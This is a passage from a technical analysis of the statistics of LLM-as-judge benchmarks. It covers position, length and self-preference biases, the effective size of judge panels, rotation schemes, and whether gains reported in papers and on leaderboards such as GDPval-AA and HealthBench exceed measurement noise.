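The fixed order gives A a false lead. Randomizing the order removes that lead on average, but it also makes the winner of each order-dependent prompt random, which gives the score a third more variance than judging both orders. With both orders, each model wins once on those prompts, so each prompt counts as half a win. If half of the prompts were order-dependent, judging 500 prompts in both orders would be as precise as judging 1,000 prompts in a random order.

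A fixed order does less harm when every model is compared with the same baseline. Ayyagari always showed the baseline's answer first and the tested model's answer second, so the average disadvantage applied to all ten models and cancelled out in the gaps between them. Differences in how much each model loses by coming second don't cancel out. If Anand's spread of 7.3 points were entirely real, it would typically shift the gap between two systems by about 5 points. But much of the spread could be chance, because it comes from only about 20 prompts and four judges per system. If order changed the outcome in a quarter of comparisons, chance alone would produce a spread of 5 or 6 points.

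Ayyagari checked for position bias in a pilot with 80 prompts, two judges and two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite. The same model won all ten runs in either order. He notes that these two models differ clearly in quality, so the pilot can't rule out an effect on closer pairs.

Judging both orders removes even the part of the position bias that differs between models, because each model's advantage is added once and subtracted once. The bias still shrinks the measured gap between the models. If the judge would otherwise choose A on 60% of prompts but a quarter of all verdicts depend on the order, A's win rate falls to 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 50%, or 57.5%. Using a random order shrinks the gap by the same amount.

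The score also depends on the rule for combining the two verdicts. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, records a tie whenever the two orders disagree. A win in one order and a tie in the other is therefore worth half a point, whereas averaging the two verdicts would give three-quarters.

When a judging method produces a tie, it may have removed a bias or missed a real difference. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) distinguishes these cases by testing each method on different kinds of answer pairs. In some pairs, the answers have the same content and only one displays citations, so a tie is correct. In others, one answer is moderately better, so a tie means the method missed the difference. A method that produces more ties on both kinds has become less sensitive as well as less biased.

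Zarei and colleagues made the judge itself less sensitive to order by letting it declare two summaries equal and having it assess them criterion by criterion. Together, these changes cut disagreement between verdicts in the two orders by 44% to 65% in all eight combinations of judge and layout. The study measured only consistency, so the new verdicts aren't necessarily closer to what people would choose.

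Major benchmarks already control the order in which the judge sees the answers. Arena-Hard runs each comparison in both orders, and Artificial Analysis randomises the order in GDPval-AA. Such controls are less common in research papers. In Anand's audit, only 15.9% of papers that compared systems with an AI judge reported controlling the order.

### Length

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove length bias, because the longer answer is longer in either position. On the first drafts of the summaries, the four judges in Zarei and colleagues' study chose the longer draft in about 74% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. The winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average.

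They then had a program count the words in each draft and send it back to the model until it was close to 10% of the article's length. When asked for that length, models met the target in only 7% to 60% of first drafts, depending on the model. With lengths nearly equal, the longer summary still won 57% of the time.

The fall from 74% to 57% doesn't measure bias alone, because a longer summary can also contain more of the article. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 study of bias corrections that shares its title with the 2024 paper, tests padding and completeness separately. The longer answer adds only filler in the first test, while in the second the shorter answer is a truncated version of the longer one, so the longer one is better. Three judges preferred the padded answer in the first test, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no preference. The fourth, a Claude judge, slightly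 preferred the concise one (−0.12). In the second test, all four could usually detect the missing content, and recognised the complete answer with 88% to 100% accuracy.

A bias like this cancels if both models are the longer one equally often. Suppose two models are equally good and the longer answer gains 4 points of win probability, so it wins 54% of the time. If model A's answer is longer on 75% of prompts, its net gain is

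0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2 points

and its win rate is 52% instead of 50%. With 500 prompts, the 95% interval extends 4.4 points to either side and hides the error. With 10,000 prompts, the interval runs from 51% to 53%, and A appears to be the better model.

*AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that judge recorded speech, found a case where length bias cancelled. Every judge significantly preferred longer responses, but the preference didn't favour particular models, and the rank correlation with the human ranking stayed above 0.9. On prompts from the public text benchmarks, however, Anand found that length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems, so some models scored higher partly because they wrote more, although some of the extra text may have been useful.

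Length-controlled AlpacaEval, introduced in 2024, estimates the effect of length and removes it. In simplified form, it fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

log-odds of a win = model's strength relative to the baseline + effect of the prompt + c × length difference

The software estimates c from how a model's results change when its answers are longer or shorter than the baseline's. It then sets the length difference to zero and recalculates the win rate. In the example with two equal models, the length term would raise A's win probability from 50% to 54%, and removing it would bring the figure back to 50%. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary wordiness, this correction made AlpacaEval harder to manipulate and brought its ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's.

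Arena-Hard's optional "style control" similarly adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model for answer length and for the density of headers, bold text and lists. When Li and colleagues applied it to both Arena-Hard and human votes, agreement between the two rankings was 98.6%, compared with 94.4% when they applied it only to the votes.

The instruction to answer in detail, which had raised Llama-3.1-70B's score by 9 points, was one of several that they tested:

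| Instruction | Raw score | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Answer in detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use markdown formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| Avoid markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Style control narrowed the range of scores from 16.0 points to 6.8. Extra formatting had raised the markdown version's raw score by only 0.4 points, but after the correction this version was 6.8 points below the original. Style control applies the same coefficients to every model, so it can overcorrect for one that adds formatting without gaining much from it.

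The main objection to any such correction is that longer answers are often better. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes a 2024 analysis that attributed most of the advantage of long answers to the extra information in them, but also cites evidence that judges prefer long answers even when those answers are wrong. The regression can't separate useful detail from padding if both increase with length, so c includes some of each.

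The two positions partly concern different questions. The raw win rate measures the judge's preference between the answers as users would receive them. The length-controlled rate estimates that preference if the model wrote answers as long as the baseline's, which it may never do. For a model whose answers are nearly always longer, the estimate extrapolates from the few prompts where its answers weren't longer.

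On AlpacaEval 2, all three of Ayyagari's judges gave Qwen3-235B a higher raw win rate than Claude Opus 4.5, but Qwen's answers were also longer, averaging 2,577 characters to Claude's 1,471. Ayyagari tried two corrections for length. One kept only the prompts on which a model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length, and the other fitted a logistic regression for each model. After correction, the winner depended on the judge and the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, preferred Claude Opus 4.5 under the first correction.

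Neither correction is clearly the right one. Keeping only answers of similar length discards data, and the remaining prompts can differ between the two models, so the comparison is no longer fully paired. The regression keeps all the prompts, but its result depends on the curve it assumes. Ayyagari therefore treats the result as dependent on the metric.

In another comparison, all three judges preferred Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B on raw win rates. Qwen3-Next-80B wrote the longer answers, but the judges still preferred it under both corrections. A lead that holds under several reasonable corrections is much stronger evidence than one that appears under only one.

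Rubric benchmarks also need a length correction, and their designers have to choose its rate. HealthBench Professional's rate is 1.47 points per 500 characters, about half of HealthBench's 2.99. An answer 1,000 characters over the standard length loses about 6 points on HealthBench and 3 on HealthBench Professional. Artificial Analysis uses the same corrections for its headline scores and publishes the raw score and average answer length, so readers can try a different rate.

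OpenAI's comparisons differ in how much they depend on the length-penalty rate. GPT-5.5 Instant's lead over GPT-5.3 Instant would disappear only if the rate exceeded 7 points per 500 characters. Its lead over GPT-5.2 Instant exists only with the length correction and depends on the rate chosen. That lead would disappear if the rate fell to about 1.3, so at HealthBench Professional's rate the two models would be practically tied.

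### Self-preference

A judge may rate its own answers highly because it is biased or because the answers are good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a win rate alone can't distinguish the two. A strong model should prefer its own answers fairly often, so researchers need an independent estimate of the answers' quality to tell bias from merit.

To measure self-preference, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted "gold" judgment of each answer from the judge's own score. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical method for measuring the same bias. For ratings on a scale, the analyst also has to allow for the judge's general leniency. Suppose a judge rates its own answers 8.0 and other models' answers 7.5, while human graders give them 7.7 and 7.2. The judge overrates both by 0.3 points, so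 it is lenient but shows no self-preference.

Another difficulty is that a judge makes more mistakes on hard questions, including those it answered wrongly itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answers with how often it prefers wrong answers from a model of similar ability. If it preferred its own wrong answer to a better one 30% of the time and the other model's wrong answer 27% of the time (invented figures), 3 percentage points would count as self-preference and the other 27 as ordinary error.

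A judge can also favour its own answers without recognising them. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* explains that graders usually work out the answer themselves. Two copies of a model are more likely to reach the same conclusion, right or wrong, so one tends to mark the other correct. This would produce the same false gap as favouritism in the usual sense.

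Recent estimates of average self-preference are small. Zarei and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120b both to write summaries and to judge them, and found no overall self-preference relative to the other judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated selections that they and other models had made. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw preference for its own selections, but nearly every other judge also rated them among the best. After the analysis controlled for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good selections from bad, no positive self-preference remained on average. The effect still varied widely between judges, so the average is a poor guide to the bias of the one judge that a benchmark uses.

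Anand attributes only 0.8% to 4.8% of the model-by-judge interaction to self-preference. This share is calculated over all pairings of system and judge, and few of them involve a judge's own model, so a small share can still mean a sizeable bonus in those few. If each judge's own model accounted for 3 of the 42 systems, those percentages of the MT-Bench interaction would correspond to a bonus of roughly 0.06 to 0.14 points on the 0–5 scale. That is 1 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, about the size of the leads that developers announce.

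In Zhu and colleagues' MT-Bench scores, the three judges unrelated to either model put Gemini 3 Flash ahead of GPT-5.2 by an average of 0.16 points out of 10. Gemini 3 Flash, as a judge, gave almost exactly the same margin, while GPT-5.2's margin differed from that average by 0.63 points in its own favour.

Ayyagari found a similar pattern on Arena-Hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge to rank itself above Qwen3-235B, and all three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher. Self-preference could explain this, or the judges may have treated the cut-off answers in his data differently. The Claude judges may also have similar biases because they come from one family, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges. Ayyagari suggests regenerating the cut-off answers with a higher limit and judging them again. Adding a judge from a third family would also help.

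Excluding a judge's own answers doesn't fully remove self-preference bias. The judges in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) never scored their own answers, but the paper examines whether they favour other models from the same family. It cites earlier work that found such a preference even when judges used rubrics. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges also favour related "student" models, such as those trained on text the judge wrote. Developers often train on text from other companies' models, so a company's name doesn't always reveal the connection.

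Hiding the models' names doesn't fully remove self-preference either. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that self-preference fell when they replaced a few words in each answer with synonyms, but returned when they removed more of the stylistic differences between the answers. They suggest that a judge can recognise its own work by its meaning as well as its wording.

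Some current benchmarks use a judge that is also one of the rated models. Code2Video-AA, in which models write code for short videos, uses Gemini 4 Argon as its only judge and also rates it. For its legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis checked three judges for self-preference and found minimal bias, but it averages their verdicts as a precaution.

Self-preference can cancel when both models have the same relationship to the judge. In the document-retrieval study, GPT-5.1 wrote both answers in every pair and also judged them, so neither answer had an advantage as the judge's own work. HealthBench's standard judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so any preference for OpenAI models should largely cancel between GPT-5.5 Instant and its predecessor, although one of them may resemble the judge more closely. That preference wouldn't cancel if either model were compared with Claude or Gemini.

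### Which biases design can remove

Position bias is the easiest of the three to remove. Judging each pair of answers in both orders removes it from the gap between the models' scores, even when it affects the models unequally, but requires twice as many verdicts. Randomizing the order also removes it on average, but leaves more noise.

Designers can reduce length bias by setting length requirements in the prompts. Anand selected prompts with explicit format and length requirements, and the correlation between length and score on them was −0.004, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 on the public benchmarks. This approach suits tasks where a length limit is natural. For open-ended questions, the designer has to decide how much extra length is worth, and if that decision changes which model leads, the lead isn't evidence of a better model.

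Self-preference creates a lasting false gap between two models whenever one is more similar to the judge than the other. Swapping the order of the answers or adding more prompts doesn't reduce the gap, and rewriting the answers has reduced it only partly. A developer comparing its model with a competitor's can avoid the most obvious form of self-preference by using a judge from a third company, but that judge may have other biases that favour one of the two models.

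## Whether a panel of judges removes the error of one

A developer who doesn't trust one judge can average the verdicts of several, which should cancel some of their biases because different judges have different ones. Position bias is an example. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges built from five small open models. Every judge's accuracy changed by more than 10 percentage points depending on the position of the better answer. But some judges favoured the first position and others the second, so the average of all ten has less position bias than most of the individual judges.

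The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem describes the ideal case, in which judges make their errors independently. If nine such judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), an evaluation toolkit that includes a panel of judges, cites a 2024 study in which a mixed panel of smaller models outperformed a single leading judge for as little as a seventh of the cost. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), two judges were enough to reduce bias, and judges beyond the third added little.

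### The effective number of judges

Condorcet's result requires independent errors, but AI judges often make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of n judges has errors with variance v, and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

Var(average) = (v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of m independent judges would have a variance of v / m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges:

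effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The denominator is the design effect that applies to grouped prompts, with judges in place of prompts. As the number of judges n grows, the effective number of judges approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges from seven model families. That makes the panel equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Five judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to 1.95, and a panel of any size to no more than about 2.6.

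*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) obtained a similar figure from 21 judge configurations (seven models with three prompts each). The studies used quite different tasks.

| Study | Judges | Task | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | 0.391 | 2.18 |
| Kohli | The same 9 models | Pick the better of two answers | 0.440 | 1.99 |
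| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | Pick the better of two answers | 0.206 | 3.51 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Pick the better of two answers | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 7 models, 3 prompts each | Check whether a product description supports a stated detail, such as the colour | 0.36 | 2.6 |

### What a panel adds to its best judge

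For the sentence task, Kohli used 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, and took the most common label as correct. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges' errors were independent, the panel's accuracy was about 94%. On the other three datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual and simulated accuracy.

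*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found no clear gain from a panel. In seven comparisons, the median of several judges never clearly beat the most accurate single judge. But a developer needs correct labels to know which judge is most accurate, and without them a panel still protects against choosing a bad one.

In the product task, the panel did beat each individual judge, with 95.0% accuracy against 92.1% for the best one. This comparison favours the panel, because Scarinci and colleagues accepted a reference label without human review when the panel agreed with it. That was the case for 89% of the labels, and an expert supplied the rest.

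The average error correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. By the formula, three judges from one family are equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, and three from different families to about 1.8. The majority vote was right 91.8% of the time on average when it combined three families with one prompt each, compared with 89.9% when it combined three prompts within one family. However, each family had only one model, so the "within-family" figure compares a model with itself under different prompts.

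Evidence on separate models from the same company is less encouraging. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Anand found that five open judges disagreed about twice as much across families as within them, but that mixing families did not reduce the number of judges a benchmark needed.

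A higher effective number doesn't always mean better verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues added five weak open judges to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83. But the majority of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok.

### Counting votes as separate observations

Correlated errors also affect significance tests. Ten judges voting on 100 prompts produce 1,000 votes but far fewer independent observations. Using repeated samples of 100 answer pairs, Hossain and colleagues compared a test that treats every vote as independent with one that treats each pair as a single observation. For one category of prompts, the vote-based test found a significant difference in 79% of samples and the pair-based test in 52%. Only the vote-based test found a difference in 28% of samples for that category, 22% for factual questions,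 and at most 2% for mathematics and precise instructions.

These samples compared answers already labelled better with answers labelled worse, so there was a real difference to find. Counting votes separately is riskier when two models are equally good. At a correlation of 0.206, it understates the variance by a factor of 2.85, and a test at the 5% level would find a difference that doesn't exist about 25% of the time. Analysts can avoid this without collecting more votes by averaging the judges' votes on each prompt before they run the paired test.

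### Shared mistakes and shared preferences

Error correlation measures how often judges are wrong about the same answers, but not whether their errors favour one model, which is what distorts the gap between two models' scores.

Suppose ten judges rate answers out of 100, and all of them overrate model A by 2 points. Each judge also makes its own random errors on individual answers, typically of 20 points. Across both models' answers, the judges' errors have a correlation of about 0.0025, so the formula gives an effective number of 9.8 judges. But their average still gives A a false lead of 2 points. Now suppose all ten judges are too strict on hard prompts, by the same amount for both models, and make no other errors. The correlation is 1 and the effective number is 1, but the judges' average gives the correct gap between the models.

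The effective numbers in the table don't apply directly to a leaderboard, because Kohli's sentence task and the product task didn't compare models, and the studies of answer pairs didn't measure whether the judges favoured the same model.

For a leaderboard, the correlation that matters is between the judges' preferences for particular models. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, works out its effect. If these preferences have variance b² and correlation r, the average of k judges retains a variance of

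b² × (r + (1 − r) / k)

Adding judges shrinks the second part but leaves b²r unchanged. In his example with 20 equally good models, one judge overstates the winner by 2.09 units on a log-odds scale. Ten judges reduce this to 0.66 if their preferences are unrelated. If r is 0.9, ten judges reduce it to 1.07, and no number of judges could reduce it below 0.89. The inputs are illustrative, since he has not estimated r for a real panel, which would require answers of known quality.

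Agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had judges predict the results of A/B tests, experiments that compare two versions of a product on real users. Judges with different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as they agreed with the actual results.

### Three ways to use a panel

The simplest way to use a panel is to have every judge score the answers to every prompt. Five judges then cost five times as much as one. Picking one judge at random for each prompt is cheaper, but a judge biased toward a particular model may by chance score more than its share of that model's answers.

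CyclicJudge, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in March 2026, replaces the random choice with a rotation. The benchmark shuffles the prompts and assigns them to the judges in turn. On MT-Bench's 80 questions, each of five judges scores 16, so evaluating a model takes 80 calls, the same as with a single judge. Every judge has equal weight, so the judges' average deviations from the panel cancel exactly.

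Zhu and colleagues compared the methods using the same number of judge calls per model, N = 400, or five per question. Here a is the variance between a model's answers to the same prompt, d is the variance between the five judges' average scores for that model, and r is the remaining variance. The last column shows how often each method ranked a different model first than the full panel did.

| Method | Variance of a model's score on fixed prompts | Value for GPT-5.2 | Different leader |
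|---|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | d + (a + r) / N | 0.341 | 51.3% |
| A random judge for each answer | (a + d + r) / N | 0.0024 | 32.8% |
| All five judges on each answer | (5a + r) / N | 0.0024 | 27.2% |
| Rotation | (a + r) / N | 0.0016 | 20.0% |

When all five judges score each answer, the 400 calls cover only one answer per question, while the other methods cover five. That is why a counts five times in this method's formula. The comparison includes only judge calls, so a developer whose model is expensive to run may still prefer to collect fewer answers and have every judge score them.

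Rotation reduced the variance by 27% to 40% compared with random assignment when the 80 questions stayed the same. If the claim is about similar questions in general, the choice of questions adds 0.0079 to each method's variance for GPT-5.2, which cuts the reduction from 35% to about 8%. On MindEval, all three panel methods identified the same leader every time.

When comparing two models, a simpler way to get much of rotation's advantage is to have the same randomly chosen judge score both models' answers to a prompt, because a strict judge then lowers both scores. Zhu and colleagues' figures for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 imply that, with 400 calls per model on fixed prompts, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 0.072 points if each model gets its own random judges, 0.058 if they share the random judge, and 0.057 with rotation.

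Whichever method a benchmark uses, the panel's shared preferences remain in the score.

### A second judge or more prompts

A developer who can afford twice as many judge calls can add a second judge on the same prompts or double the number of prompts for one judge. Doubling the prompts halves the model-by-prompt error, σ²(mp)/n, while a second judge halves the model-by-judge interaction, σ²(mj). Either choice halves the rest of the error. The second judge is therefore the better choice when

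number of prompts > σ²(mp) / σ²(mj)

Anand's variances for nine judges on MT-Bench give a threshold of 0.286 / 0.029, or about 10 prompts. For the six current judges, the threshold is about 26 if σ²(mp) stays the same. The figures from his pairwise test imply a threshold of at most about 100 prompts, although that test was small. He calculates that adding a second judge to a test with 500 pairwise prompts would lower the minimum detectable difference from 10.1 to 7.5 percentage points (a 5% test with no allowance for power). Keeping one judge and increasing the prompts from 500 to 805 would lower it only to 9.8.

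MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 all exceed these thresholds, so for a claim about judges in general, adding a second judge would help them more than doubling the number of prompts. For a claim about one named judge, the interaction isn't an error, and only adding prompts helps.

Rotation also lets a developer add a judge without paying for more calls. Splitting the existing prompts evenly between two judges halves the interaction's contribution, and any extra budget can go to new prompts. The second judge should be about as accurate as the first, since a weak one can make the verdicts worse. Kohli's panel had nine judges, and removing any one of six of them made the majority verdict more accurate.

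## Whether reported gaps in papers and model releases exceed the noise

How much these errors matter depends on the size of the reported gaps. Anand collected gaps from research papers and compared them with the noise in his own data. Readers can make similar comparisons for new models using the scores, sample sizes and confidence intervals that developers and testing firms publish.

### Gains in research papers

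Anand found 628 papers from 2024 to 2026 using search queries fixed in advance. He randomly sampled 320 of them, and 227 of those compared systems with an AI judge. These yielded 157 usable headline improvements, of which 60 were ratings he could convert to a 0–5 scale and 53 were win rates. He left out the other 44 because he couldn't convert their scales without guessing.

He converted rating gains by dividing them by the range of the scale and multiplying by 5. A gain of 0.2 points on MT-Bench's 1–10 scale becomes 0.2 × 5 / 9, or 0.11 points.

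| Reported gains | Number | Median gain | Minimum detectable difference | Gains below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rating scales | 60 | 0.28 points | 0.41 to 0.61 points | 60% to 73% |
| MT-Bench only | 17 | 0.17 points | 0.54 points | 100% |
| Win rates | 53 | 7.0 percentage points | About 10 percentage points | 70% |

The minimum detectable differences are calculated from the variances in Anand's judgments. The calculation assumes one run, a benchmark's usual number of prompts, one judge drawn at random from his panel, and a 5% significance test with no allowance for power. The range in the first row runs from the value for AlpacaEval 2 to the value for Arena-Hard.

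Nine of the 17 MT-Bench papers state how many prompts they used. Anand recalculated the threshold for each of those numbers, and all 17 gains were still below it. A second judge would help more with the win rates, reducing the share of gains below the threshold from 70% to 51%.

### One threshold for many papers

Anand considers the 60% to 73% an upper bound. Most of the 60 gains come from benchmarks he never measured, and his general rubric separates systems less well than a benchmark's own instructions do. Many papers also compare a model with a modified version of itself, so part of the judge's bias may cancel out, which would make the threshold too high.

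The MT-Bench result is more reliable because the threshold and the gains come from the same benchmark, but the threshold depends on which judges a paper's claim covers. With 80 prompts, it is 0.54 points if the claim covers judges like the nine in Anand's panel, about 0.39 if only his six current judges count and the other variances stay the same, and 0.25 if the claim covers only the judge that the paper used. The median gain of 0.17 is below all three, so at least nine of the 17 papers couldn't rule out chance even for the narrowest claim.

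A gain below the threshold may still be real, and one way to check is to look at the gains as a group. Suppose that no method in these papers truly improved anything, each paper ran one comparison, and only positive results appeared. Half of the published gains would then be smaller than 0.67 standard errors, which is about a third of the minimum detectable difference. For win rates, the median gain would be 3.5 points. The actual median is twice that, so the gains are probably not all noise, although most are too small to confirm individually.

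For MT-Bench, the same calculation gives a median of 0.09 points if the claim is about one named judge and 0.19 if it is about judges in general. The median reported gain is 0.17, which is between the two and close to the second. The papers' judges probably preferred many of the new methods, but the gains are no larger than differences between judges could produce.

The order of the answers also affects win rates. Anand measured an 8.6-point advantage for the answer shown first, which is larger than the median published gain, and few of the papers report controlling the order.

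### What papers disclose

Papers often leave out the details readers need to estimate the margin of error themselves. The table shows how many of the 227 papers reported each detail.

| Information | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge | 91.2% |
| Number of prompts | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |

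A language model coded the papers and had to quote evidence from each. Anand then had a person code 30 papers without seeing the model's answers, and the two agreed on 88% of the entries. They disagreed about repetition in only one paper. The share of papers that give the judge's version is less certain, because the person accepted vaguer descriptions than the model did. The figure for repetition is probably too high, since it includes papers that repeated a comparison only to swap the order of the answers.

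About 64% of the papers state both the judge and the number of prompts, which Anand considers the minimum needed to calculate a margin. Gains from these papers exceeded the MT-Bench threshold 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. He suggests that papers reporting their number of prompts tend to have used more of them. But the two groups contain only 35 and 25 gains, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

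### First place on GDPval-AA

Some leaderboards publish confidence intervals, so readers can directly check whether a lead exceeds the noise. The table shows the top seven entries on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* on November 26, 2026. Each model had completed the 220 professional tasks once. The firm picked one of three judges for each comparison of two models' files for the same task, and the judge was not told which models had made them.

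| Entry | Elo rating and 95% interval | Points behind first | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 1866 ± 26 | – | – |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 1857 ± 25 | 9 | 36 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 ± 27 | 10 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 ± 23 | 28 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, second-highest effort | 1836 ± 22 | 30 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 ± 27 | 36 | 37 |
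| Qwen4 Max (Alibaba) | 1809 ± 24 | 57 | 35 |

By the standard Elo formula, a lead of 9 points means that Claude Opus 5.5 would win 51.3% of its comparisons with Muse Wonder Full. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the margin for the gap is

√(26² + 25²) = 36 points

The first-place entry is therefore not significantly ahead of any of the next five entries. It is significantly ahead of Qwen4 Max, even after a Bonferroni correction for comparing it with each of the other 14 entries in the top 15.

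The errors are probably not fully independent, because all the models attempt the same tasks and the firm measures every rating relative to the same fixed model. That would make the true margins of error on the gaps smaller. A correlation of about 0.1 between the errors would be enough to separate first place from sixth, but separating first from second or third would require a correlation above 0.9.

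Chance alone could produce a ranking much like this one. If the top six entries were equally good, random errors of this size would separate first place from second by an average of 8 points and from sixth by an average of 32. The actual gaps are 9 and 36. Four of the six entries are Anthropic's, so an Anthropic entry would come first about two times in three even if all six were equally good.

In Anand's data, neighbouring systems in the top ten differed by only 0.010 to 0.013 points on a 0–5 scale. He calculates that a single judge would put two such neighbours in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

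A small bias could also explain the 9-point lead. One of the three judges, Claude Opus 5, is from the same family as the leader, Opus 5.5. If that judge favoured Opus 5.5 over Muse Wonder Full by about 4 percentage points and the other two were neutral, that would account for the whole lead. There is no evidence that this happened, but it wouldn't show up in the published interval.

### Narrower intervals from fewer tasks

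Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* covers similar work with 91 tasks, fewer than half as many as GDPval-AA, but its confidence intervals are much narrower. In early December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was first with 1811 points and Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 1796, each with an interval of about ±10 points. If these intervals are right, a gap of about 14 points is statistically significant, so the 15-point lead is just large enough.

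The narrow intervals probably reflect how Artificial Analysis builds the rating. Part of it comes from judges directly comparing two models' work on analysis and presentation, and the rest comes from a pass/fail rubric. The firm says it turns the rubric results into artificial head-to-head matches, in which the model with the better result wins. Once a judge has graded every model's files, the firm can match each model against every other without further grading. With 50 opponents, 91 tasks would supply 4,550 matches per model, but all of them would reuse the same 91 pieces of that model's work.

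A rough calculation shows whether an interval can also cover the choice of tasks. Near a 50% win rate, 10 Elo points correspond to 1.4 percentage points. If a model's chance of beating its opponents varies from task to task with a standard deviation of s, the choice of n tasks alone produces a margin of

1.96 × s / √n

For AA-Briefcase, this stays within 1.4 points only if s is at most 7 percentage points, which would require a model to have almost the same chance of winning on every task. That is unlikely, because one weak spreadsheet can lose all of its matches. For GDPval-AA, with 220 tasks and a margin of 26 Elo points, s could be as high as 28 percentage points. The GDPval-AA intervals are therefore wide enough to account for the variation from the choice of tasks, but the AA-Briefcase intervals probably are not.

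The same reasoning applies to variation in the models' answers. Both benchmarks collect one answer per task. This is acceptable if the analyst treats each task as a single observation, because differences between tasks then include the randomness of the answers. An analyst who counts every match separately treats several verdicts on one lucky answer as independent evidence. Artificial Analysis uses the sandwich estimator for GDPval-AA but doesn't say whether it groups the matches by task. It doesn't explain how it calculates the AA-Briefcase intervals.

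AA-Briefcase's tasks also come from only four projects, and tasks within a project share files. If results within a project had a correlation of 0.1 (a figure assumed for illustration), the standard error would be about 80% larger under the usual formula for grouped prompts. The 15-point lead would then be well within the margin of error.

The two leaderboards also rank some models very differently. Muse Wonder Full is second on GDPval-AA and seventh on AA-Briefcase. Kimi K3.1 Pro falls from third to twelfth, 139 points behind the leader. Some of the disagreement must come from real differences between the tests, such as the rubric and the lack of internet access in AA-Briefcase. Even a correct interval for one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence about professional work in general.

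### Judge-graded results in model releases

Developers often publish less detail than Artificial Analysis does. OpenAI's September 2026 release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 63.4 for that model on HealthBench Professional. The next highest scores are 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 60.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested the Claude models itself, used GPT-5.4 as the judge, and gave no confidence intervals.

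OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now gives a higher score of 64.7. OpenAI revised the card's HealthBench results on September 22 because the original evaluations had been misconfigured, which probably explains the 1.3-point difference. That difference is about half of the announced lead over Claude Fable 5, and a confidence interval would not have accounted for a setup error.

Testing these leads properly requires the scores for each prompt. Without them, a reader can still calculate how much the two models' scores would have to differ from prompt to prompt before a lead stopped being significant:

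largest standard deviation = gap × √n / 1.96

For pass/fail scores near 50% with a correlation of 0.5 between the models, the standard deviation of these differences is 50 points. Rubric scores usually vary less.

| GPT-6 Astra's lead | Gap | Prompts | Significant if the standard deviation is below |
|---|---|---|---|
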